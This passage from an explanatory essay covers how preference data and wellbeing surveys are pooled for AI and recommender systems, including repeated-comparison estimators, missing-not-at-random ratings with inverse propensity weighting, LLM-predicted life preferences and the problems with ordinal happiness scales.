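These bounds are worst cases, so they do not measure how much average utility real systems lose. Gölz and colleagues suggest that β is about 4.6 if people choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, which gives a bound of 2.34. The guarantees also cover only the average over all users. Brodkey and Tamez (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that Nash learning's guarantee for the whole population does not extend to groups within it.

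### Asking the same person more than once

A system can estimate how strong each person's preference is by asking them to compare A and B several times. Someone who prefers B by 1.0 will almost never choose A, while someone who prefers A by 0.2 will choose B about a quarter of the time. The system has to analyze each person's answers separately, because pooling everyone's answers would still give 55%.

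Even two answers per person can reveal disagreement between people. In the population of three quarters and one quarter, two answers from the same person match 70% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone prefers A by 0.04. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much people disagree, and correct the training accordingly. They present this as an approximation, because two answers are not always enough. For example, if a third of people preferred A by 1.0 and the rest preferred B by 0.14, A would again win 55% of comparisons and two answers would match 70% of the time, but A's average utility would be 0.24 higher than B's.

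Aiyer and Shao worked out how many answers per person are enough to rank options by average utility. The obvious method is to estimate each person's preference, cut off values outside the possible range, and average the results. The number of answers this requires can grow with 1/gap², where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility between any two options. The cutoff causes this growth because it makes the strongest preferences look weaker than they are.

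A better method uses harmonic numbers, H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, with H(0) = 0. If a person chooses A in w of her d comparisons, the method estimates her preference for A as

(H(w) − H(d − w)) / β

Someone who chooses A in 9 of 12 comparisons gets an estimate of (2.829 − 1.833)/5, or about 0.20. Someone who chooses B all 12 times gets −0.62. Her true preference may be −1.0, though, because 12 identical answers show that it is strong but not how strong.

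The formula works because its expected value equals the first d terms of a series that adds up to the person's true preference:

(1/β) × Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k) / k

where p is her chance of choosing A and k runs from 1 upwards. In the example, averaging over the two groups gives the following:

| Answers per person | Expected estimate of A's advantage |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.020 |
| 3 | +0.032 |
| 6 | +0.023 |
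| 11 | +0.002 |
| 12 | −0.002 |
| 20 | −0.023 |
| 100 | −0.080 |
| No limit | −0.100 |

The expected estimate does not have the correct sign until each person has given 12 answers. A few repetitions make it slightly worse, because the estimate for the majority is nearly complete after a few terms, while the estimate for the minority keeps growing slowly.

Twelve answers per person is also a bare minimum, because the expected value is then so close to 0 that the system would need about 160,000 people for a 95% chance of getting the sign right. With 20 answers each, about 800 people would be enough.

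The missing terms of the series shrink exponentially as d increases, so the number of answers a person must give grows only as log(1/gap). Each halving of the gap adds roughly a fixed number of answers. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. But the fixed number can be large when people have very strong preferences, and with the harmonic formula it can be about 100 at β = 5.

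Another of their methods asks most people for one or two answers and a few people for many, giving extra weight to the later answers. In simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 answers per person on average. This requires much less repetition, although somebody still has to answer the same question many times.

These methods assume that a person's repeated answers are independent, as Bayesian elicitation does when it repeats questions, but someone who compares the same two texts twice may remember her first answer and repeat it. If everyone in the example repeated their first answer 12 times, the harmonic formula would treat every preference as strong and put A ahead by 0.06. Asking people to compare new responses to similar prompts might help, but a person's preference could then differ from one prompt to the next. Aiyer and Shao tested their methods on simulated votes, some of them based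 on scores fitted to real LM Arena data, so we still don't know how close people's repeated answers are to being independent.

A company that knows each rater's type can collect labels from every type of user. Shirali and colleagues show how to train a model directly on these labels so that it learns the average preference. With more than three types, though, any such direct method must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. In a test with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text, training this way raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which uses all the data but takes more computation.

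### Whether average utility is the right target

The argument for average utility is that it counts everyone equally and gives more weight to people with more at stake. In the Pell Grant example, it favours mentioning the grant, because the benefit to a few students outweighs the inconvenience to the rest.

Shirali and colleagues give a more technical argument. A person's comparisons reveal only the differences between her utilities, so adding the same amount to all of them changes none of her choices. They prove that, among rules that score each option using only people's utilities for that option, only weighted averages produce rankings that such additions cannot change. Giving everyone the same weight is then the natural choice.

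A rule that selects the answer that is best for the worst-off group fails this test. Suppose again that each person's less preferred answer is worth 0 to her. The worst-off group gets 0 with either A or B, so the rule ranks them equally. If we add 0.1 to the majority's utilities for both answers, the rule selects B. If we add 0.1 to the minority's instead, it selects A. We couldn't tell which addition is correct from any comparison of A with B.

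A related rule avoids this problem by choosing the answer that makes the largest loss to any person as small as possible, where a loss is measured against that person's favourite answer. The minority lose 1.0 if the system chooses A, while the majority lose only 0.2 if it chooses B, so the rule selects B. This protects people with a lot to lose, but a very small group could block something that everyone else wants.

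The rules disagree even when the system knows everyone's preferences exactly:

| Rule | Choice in the example |
|---|---|
| Highest average utility | B |
| Smallest loss for the group that loses most | B |
| Majority of people | A |
| Highest pooled score | A |
| Random dictatorship | A 75% of the time, B 25% |

Majority rule does not require anyone to compare the strength of different people's preferences. That is a real advantage, because average utility depends on an assumption about β that choices cannot test. Suppose the people who prefer B also prefer it by only 0.2 but choose five times as consistently, with a β of 25. They would make exactly the same choices as before, however often the system asked them. But A's average utility would now be higher by 0.10. A system that assumes the same β for everyone treats careful raters as people with strong feelings. (Self-reports raise a similar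 difficulty, which the next section covers.)

Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A small group that badly wants a chatbot to insult its opponents could outweigh a large group that mildly objects. Majority rule would prevent this, but it would drop the Pell Grant. It can also fail to produce a winner, since one majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. Nash learning handles such cycles by giving each answer some of the time.

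Average utility seems the better default when some people have much more at stake than others and the system has good evidence of what they stand to lose. Consistent choices alone are weak evidence of what someone stands to lose. A company could decide separately which preferences should not count, such as a wish to harm others. Shirali and colleagues regard the choice of rule as a social and political question, and note that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

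### Showing people more than one option

Visitors to a leaderboard can try several models, so no single model has to satisfy everyone. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations choosing among six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from a (best) to f (worst), and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. In the second, rankings are more varied, and everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Each pair of models has the same win rate in both populations, so a pooled score puts a, b and c at the top in both. That top three includes everyone's favourite in the second population, but in the first it consists of the three models that 40% of people like least.

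Haghtalab and colleagues propose that, for any model outside the top k, at most 1/k of users should prefer it to every model in the top k. The top three in the divided population fail this test because 40% of people prefer f to all three, which is more than the limit of one third. Putting f in the top three would fix the problem.

They also give a method for building such a ranking by asking each person for a number of comparisons roughly proportional to k. For a single list of k models, the method guarantees a limit of about 16/k instead of 1/k. That guarantee is useless for a top ten, because 16/10 is more than 100% of people. But in experiments based on LM Arena data, the method did much better than its guarantee, while the ordinary ranking sometimes failed the test.

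### Whether personalisation avoids the problem

A chatbot or streaming service can also give different people different answers. Giving each person whichever of A and B they prefer raises average utility in the example to 0.40, compared with 0.25 for giving everyone B.

The service can get most of this gain without knowing much about each person. If it asks each person to compare A and B once, and from then on gives her the one she chose, average utility is about 0.36. Some people who prefer A get B by mistake, but each loses only 0.2, while almost everyone with a strong preference for B gets it. In the Pell Grant example, a chatbot could ask students whether they will need help paying for college.

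Personalisation makes the rule for combining preferences less important, but a service still needs one. It has little data about a new user, so it has to start with recommendations that suit people in general. When it predicts her tastes from those of similar people, it is still combining choices, but from a smaller group.

Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone. Shirali and colleagues mention cases where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A chatbot should tell people the same thing about whether a vaccine works, even if they would like different answers. Whether it helps someone write a threatening letter affects the recipient as well as the person who asked. In such cases a company still has to choose a rule, and its users may reasonably expect to know what it is.

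Personalisation also doesn't settle conflicts within one person. A service whose only user was the late-night viewer would still have to decide how much weight to give her request on Sunday. If she makes most of her choices late at night, a score pooled from all her choices will mostly reflect her late-night ones.

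## Who responds, and whether their answers can be compared

A pooled score also leaves out everyone who did not respond. In August and September 2006, Yahoo ran a study on LaunchCast, an internet radio service whose listeners could rate each song from 1 to 5 as it played. Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, compared two sets of ratings for the same 1,000 songs. About 250,000 were ratings 15,400 listeners had chosen to give while using the service. The other 54,000 came from 5,400 of those listeners, who each rated ten songs picked at random. High ratings were far less common among the ratings of randomly picked songs.

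### Ratings that are missing for a reason

The listeners had not become harsher. An earlier account of the study, by Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012; first published in 2007), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, found about 1,700 cases in which someone had rated the same song in both settings, and the two ratings mostly agreed. What differed was which songs people had rated. The researchers estimated how likely Yahoo was to have a listener's rating of a song, depending on what that rating would be:

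| Rating the listener would give | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Yahoo had it | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

Yahoo was therefore about 16 times as likely to have a listener's rating of a song she loved as of a song she hated.

Statisticians call ratings "missing at random" if the chance that a rating is missing does not depend on its value or on the value of any other missing rating. The Yahoo ratings almost certainly break this condition. In a survey, 65% of the listeners said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. However, 78% said they "very often" rated songs they hated, not far below the 94% for songs they loved. Listeners' decisions about which songs to rate can therefore explain only part of the 16-fold gap. Much of the rest probably arose because LaunchCast used ratings to decide what to play, so people seldom heard music they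 hated.

Missing ratings also distort tests of recommenders. Engineers usually test a system by hiding some of the ratings they have and checking how well it predicts them. When Marlin and Zemel did this with ratings that listeners had chosen to give, a standard model beat two models that accounted for missing ratings, but it did worse than both on the random songs. The random songs are the better test, because a recommender has to choose among songs the listener has not rated.

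### Giving more weight to people who rarely respond

Suppose a service has 100 users, half of whom would rate an item 5 and half 1, so the true mean is 3. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second respond, the service receives 40 fives and 10 ones, for a mean of 4.2.

Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by giving more weight to the kinds of response that are more often missing. A propensity, p, is the chance that a particular person responds. The estimate of the mean is

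(1/N) × Σ y/p

where N is the number of users, y is a rating, and the sum runs over the people who responded. Each five counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each one counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The 40 fives then stand for 50 people, the 10 ones stand for another 50, and the weighted mean is 3. The method is right on average because someone with a 20% chance of responding is absent four times out of five, and counts five times when she is present.

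Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought this method to recommenders from medical statistics, where researchers also see how only some patients respond to a drug. In one test they filled in a full table of film ratings, so that they knew the true answers, and then revealed about 5% of it, mostly high ratings. They compared two faulty sets of predictions. One predicted a 5 for some films that people would rate 1. The other made the same number of mistakes with films that people would rate 4, which is a much smaller error:

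| | Films rated 1 predicted as 5 | Films rated 4 predicted as 5 |
|---|---|---|
| True average error | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| Estimate from revealed ratings | 0.011 | 0.173 |
| Estimate with weighting | 0.102 | 0.026 |

Without weighting, the worse predictions looked far better, because people rarely reveal the ratings that would expose them.

Weighting also improved predictions for real people. On Yahoo's random songs, the average error fell from 1.15 stars to 0.81. In another experiment, 290 people looked for a coat in a made-up online shop, then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Weighting reduced the average error from 0.92 to 0.86 when the researchers trained on ratings of the coats people had looked at and tested on ratings of the random ones.

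The smaller gain for coats may have to do with how they estimated the propensities. For the songs, they used some of the random ratings, but for the coats they used only facts about the shoppers and the coats, such as age, colour and whether the shop had promoted the coat. The coat estimates are accurate only if, among similar shoppers and similar coats, people's opinions did not affect which coats they looked at.

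### When the correction fails

The service with 100 users could not have worked out the propensities from its own records, which contain 40 fives, 10 ones and 50 users who gave no rating. Given these records, the true mean could be anywhere from 2.6, if the silent users would all rate the item 1, to 4.6, if they would all rate it 5.

A small random sample can settle the matter if everyone in it answers. Suppose it shows that half of all users would rate the item 1. Among the ratings the service already has, 20% are ones, and half of all users responded. Bayes' rule then gives

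P(responds, if she would rate it 1) = 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 20%

For the Yahoo data, Schnabel and colleagues needed only 5% of the random ratings, or about 2,700, to do this. But those ratings came from people who had clicked a link to join the study and had already rated at least ten of the songs, so they provide no evidence about listeners who never rate anything.

The method cannot correct for a propensity of zero. If nobody who dislikes the item ever responds, there are no low ratings to give extra weight to. Likewise, code suggestions that an editor never shows get no responses to weight. Very low propensities are nearly as bad. If 2% of the users who dislike the item respond, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 does, and if one does, her rating has to stand for all 50. Schnabel and colleagues point out that deliberately overestimating the smallest propensities can help, because it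 makes the estimate less erratic, though it adds some bias.

Moderate mistakes in the propensities are less serious. If the service believed that 40% of the second group respond, the 10 ratings of 1 would represent 25 people instead of 50. The mean over the 75 people now represented would be about 3.7, which is wrong but better than 4.2. Schnabel and colleagues found that weighting did no worse than leaving the ratings unweighted, even when they estimated the propensities from very little data.

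Who responds depends on more than opinion. A heavily promoted song collects more ratings whatever people think of it, and the more accurate of Marlin and Zemel's two models allowed for such differences between songs. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) uses weighting to correct for several causes at once. In Anthropic's survey, people who had cut down on Claude were more likely to skip the second round. Weighting by usage would help only if those who skipped it felt much the same as people with similar usage who answered.

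### Borrowing from other people

Partial pooling is the usual way to move from recommendations that suit people in general to ones that suit a new user. It combines her responses with the population's and gives hers more weight as they accumulate.

Suppose users accept 60% of suggestions on average, and the service describes the variation between them with a Beta(6, 4) distribution, a hump-shaped curve over possible acceptance rates. With this as the prior, the calculation works as if the service had already seen each new user accept six suggestions and refuse four. After n suggestions, of which she has accepted a, the estimated chance that she accepts the next is

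(6 + a) / (10 + n)

If she refuses the first three suggestions, the estimate is 6/13, or 46%. Her own record alone would give 0%, which is much too hasty, because someone who accepts 60% of suggestions will refuse three in a row about 6% of the time.

Even if 46% is right on average, it can be badly wrong for one person. The error equals the gap between her true rate and the population's, multiplied by 10/(10 + n), so people who differ most from the average have the largest errors at every stage. The table gives the average estimate for three kinds of user:

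| True acceptance rate | At the start | After 10 suggestions | After 40 | After 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 60% | 45% | 36% | 33% |
| 10% | 60% | 35% | 20% | 15% |

After 40 suggestions, the service's estimate of how often the most unusual user accepts is still twice the actual rate, and she may well have stopped using the service by then.

The prior can be less damaging if the service knows that such people exist. Suppose three quarters of users accept 75% of suggestions and the rest accept 15%. The average is again 60%, but three refusals now make it 93% likely that the user belongs to the smaller group, and the estimate for the next suggestion drops to 19% instead of 46%. But to learn that the smaller group exists, the service needs responses from people in it. If most of them stopped using the service early or never responded, they will be missing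 from the data behind the prior too.

### What GPT-5.4 can predict about people's choices

A language model could also supply the starting belief, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked about 3,000 Americans to read pairs of invented life stories and say which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories covered work, family, hobbies and death, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. They then gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and told it to answer as an adult American. They had not yet published the human answers, so the model could not have memorised them.

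Two people who saw the same pair chose the same story 61% of the time. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did, matching it 66% of the time when the model answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it knows nothing about them as individuals. Suppose 80% of people prefer one life and 20% the other, and nobody makes mistakes. Two people picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a random person 80% of the time, but it is wrong about everyone in the minority.

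The study's estimates are close to this example. People answered as if at random about 30% of the time, compared with 6% to 9% for GPT-5.4. After allowing for this noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that an average of 20% of people truly preferred the less popular story. GPT-5.4 picked the more popular one in an estimated 86% of pairs, or 92% with reasoning. The model's advantage over another person can come entirely from answering consistently and usually picking the more popular story.

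The 20% in the minority may be different people for each pair of stories. The study does not show whether some groups, such as disabled people or the very religious, are in the minority more often than others, or whether the model is worse at predicting their choices. Abdel Haq and colleagues leave open how well it can predict the preferences of particular individuals or groups. Telling the model each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children did not meaningfully improve its predictions, and adding the person's views on money, work, risk and other matters did not help much either. They suggest that a model may struggle to connect people's characteristics with their preferences because much of the text it learned from contains little information about who wrote it.

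A model can also predict choices well but misjudge how strongly people feel. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much income people would give up for a longer life or to avoid hardship at work. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, the amounts implied by its choices were within 50% of the human amounts. It predicted choices better when it reasoned first, but the implied amounts were then off by 50% to 150%.

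A service could reasonably use such a model's answers as a prior, as Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest, provided a user's own responses can soon outweigh it. Replacing users' responses with the model's would be much riskier, because the model's answers contain far less disagreement than people's.

### Whether happiness scores can rank two groups

People can choose between two lives without rating either one with a number, but most wellbeing surveys ask for a number, or for a phrase such as "fairly happy" that researchers turn into one. *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that such answers almost never show which of two groups is happier on average, unless researchers add assumptions that the data cannot support.

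Suppose people can answer "not too happy", "fairly happy" or "very happy". Everyone in group A says "fairly happy". Half of group B says "not too happy" and half says "very happy". Which group has the higher mean depends on the values that researchers give to the three answers:

| Values of the three answers | Mean of group A | Mean of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 4 | 1 | 2 |
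| 0, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 |

The answers are ordinal, so they show the order of the three states but not the distances between them. Spacing the states equally is a convention, like the Borda count's equal steps between places in a ranking.

Each answer also covers a range of feelings. Group A might have more people than group B in the top category and fewer in the bottom one, yet not be happier, because A's members could be near the lower end of each range and B's near the upper end. Researchers usually handle this by assuming that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. Bond and Lang reply that this settles which group is happier only if the two curves are equally wide.

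Suppose people's positions on a happiness scale follow a bell curve in each of two groups. Group C has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and group D has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so D seems happier. But if each step up the scale represents a larger gain in happiness than the one before, so that someone at position x has true happiness exp(x), then a group's average happiness is exp(mean + variance/2). This is 1.65 for C and 1.38 for D, so C is now happier on average, because it has more people at the very top. Both interpretations fit the survey answers equally well, and Bond and Lang stress that the problem remains even if everybody uses the scale in the same way.

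*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* re-examines nine well-known results, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness and the claim that happiness is U-shaped over a lifetime. None of them holds without an assumption about how happiness is distributed. For example, Bond and Lang's conclusion about whether men have become happier relative to women depends on whether they assume that happiness follows a bell curve or the stretched version used for groups C and D.

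Randomised trials can have the same problem. Suppose a chatbot raises half of its users from 3 to 5 on a ten-point scale and lowers the other half from 9 to 8. The mean answer rises by 0.5, but if the step from 8 to 9 represents more than twice as much wellbeing as each step from 3 to 5, average wellbeing falls. If the chatbot had raised some users' answers and lowered nobody's, average wellbeing would have risen however much wellbeing each step represents.

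### How uneven the spacing is in practice

Bond and Lang show that a ranking can reverse, but not how strange the spacing must be to reverse it. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measure this with a number, C, which compares the gaps between neighbouring answers:

C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest possible standard deviation)

C is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap covers the whole scale. Both unequal spacings in the table for groups A and B have a C of 0.5, which Kaiser and Lepinteur consider a substantial departure from equal spacing. Smaller departures can also change which group ranks higher. If 60% of group B had said "very happy" and 40% "not too happy", B would lead under equal spacing, but any C above 0.2 could put A ahead.

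In Kaiser and Lepinteur's experiments, many people used response scales almost linearly, and very uneven spacing was rare. They then reanalysed 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, with more than 28,000 estimates. About 60% of the estimates could change sign if any spacing between response options is allowed, but only about 25% could if the spacing must be plausible. Precise estimates were less likely to change sign, as were those from natural experiments, in which chance events assign people to different conditions.

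A quarter is still a lot, and the sizes of effects are less certain than their signs. For instance, the extra income needed to make up for being unemployed varied substantially even under plausible spacings. If a large randomised trial finds a precisely estimated benefit, a company could therefore be fairly confident that the feature helps, but it should be much less confident that the feature does as much good as a pay rise of a given size.

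Another reply is to compare medians, because changing the spacing of the scale cannot change which group's median is higher. Group D has the higher median whether happiness is x or exp(x). But the median would not change if a new chatbot made the unhappiest fifth of its users much unhappier.

Response times, which can help with pooled choices, may also help with differences in feeling hidden within one answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur describe a proposal by Liu and Netzer to use them to gauge how far people's feelings are from the boundary between two answers. The problem may be small anyway, since Kaiser and Lepinteur got nearly identical results when they asked about life satisfaction with a few fixed answers and with a continuous scale.

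### When people use the same scale differently

Comparing these replies requires a 7 to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tested this with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everybody. Their main sample of 3,358 American workers on Mechanical Turk rated aspects of their own lives from 0 to 100, then answered the calibration questions. Some of these asked them to rate things such as the darkness of three grey circles. Others were vignettes, which described a situation for them to imagine and rate.

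Suppose the average person rates the three circles 30, 50 and 70. One user rates them 40, 60 and 80, so her answers are 10 points higher than average. Another rates them 10, 50 and 90, so he spreads his answers twice as widely around 50. If she rates her life satisfaction 80 and he rates his 90, both answers correspond to 70 on the average person's scale. Benjamin and colleagues found that a shift and a stretch like these describe most people's use of the scale well.

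People who gave higher ratings to circles and other shapes also tended to rate their own lives slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.12. The correlation was 0.39 for vignettes, which may be because vignettes are more like questions about one's own life. People may also fill in a vignette's missing details from their own circumstances, so happier people would imagine happier situations.

Adjusting for scale use mattered more for some purposes than for others:

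- The variation in wellbeing between people fell by more than half once the researchers removed random error and differences in scale use.
- The links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age and income barely changed.
- Several of the same links changed for anxiety, because people's use of the scale differs more around the typical anxiety score than around the typical life satisfaction score.

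As a check, the researchers asked people for their height in ordinary units and on the 0–100 scale. The two matched more closely after the adjustment. This supports the method, although it does not prove that someone who exaggerates the darkness of a circle also exaggerates her happiness. The researchers estimate that about three fifths of the differences in scale use come from habits that apply to all kinds of question. The rest are specific to a topic, so they cannot be measured by asking people to rate circles.

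Adjusting for differences in how people use response scales changed most results only modestly, which Kaiser (2026), *Comments on: Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, considers good news for the field if the pattern holds more widely. Kaiser asks whether it will hold in other cultures and in traditional surveys, and what happens when an intervention changes how people answer.

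A randomised trial balances different rating habits across its groups, so they should not bias the comparison of means. But they do affect whose improvements count most. If the two users who rated the circles both improve by 5 points on the average person's scale, she reports a gain of 5 and he reports a gain of 10. A company that maximised average reported wellbeing would give his gains twice the weight of hers. Pooling users' choices creates the same problem when a system mistakes careful raters for people with strong feelings.

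Subtracting each person's earlier answer removes a constant shift in how they use the scale, but not a stretch. The shift may also change over time. When Benjamin and colleagues questioned people again, typically seven weeks later, only about half of the variation in shifts had persisted, compared with nearly 90% of the variation in stretches.

An AI system could also change how its users answer. If a chatbot teaches people to recognise and admit their anxiety, their reported anxiety may rise even as they become calmer. Randomisation would not help, because only the group with the chatbot would change how it answers. Ratings of grey circles would probably stay the same, and so would not reveal the change. Ratings of a vignette about an anxious person might reveal it, but only if users do not fill in the missing details from their own lives.
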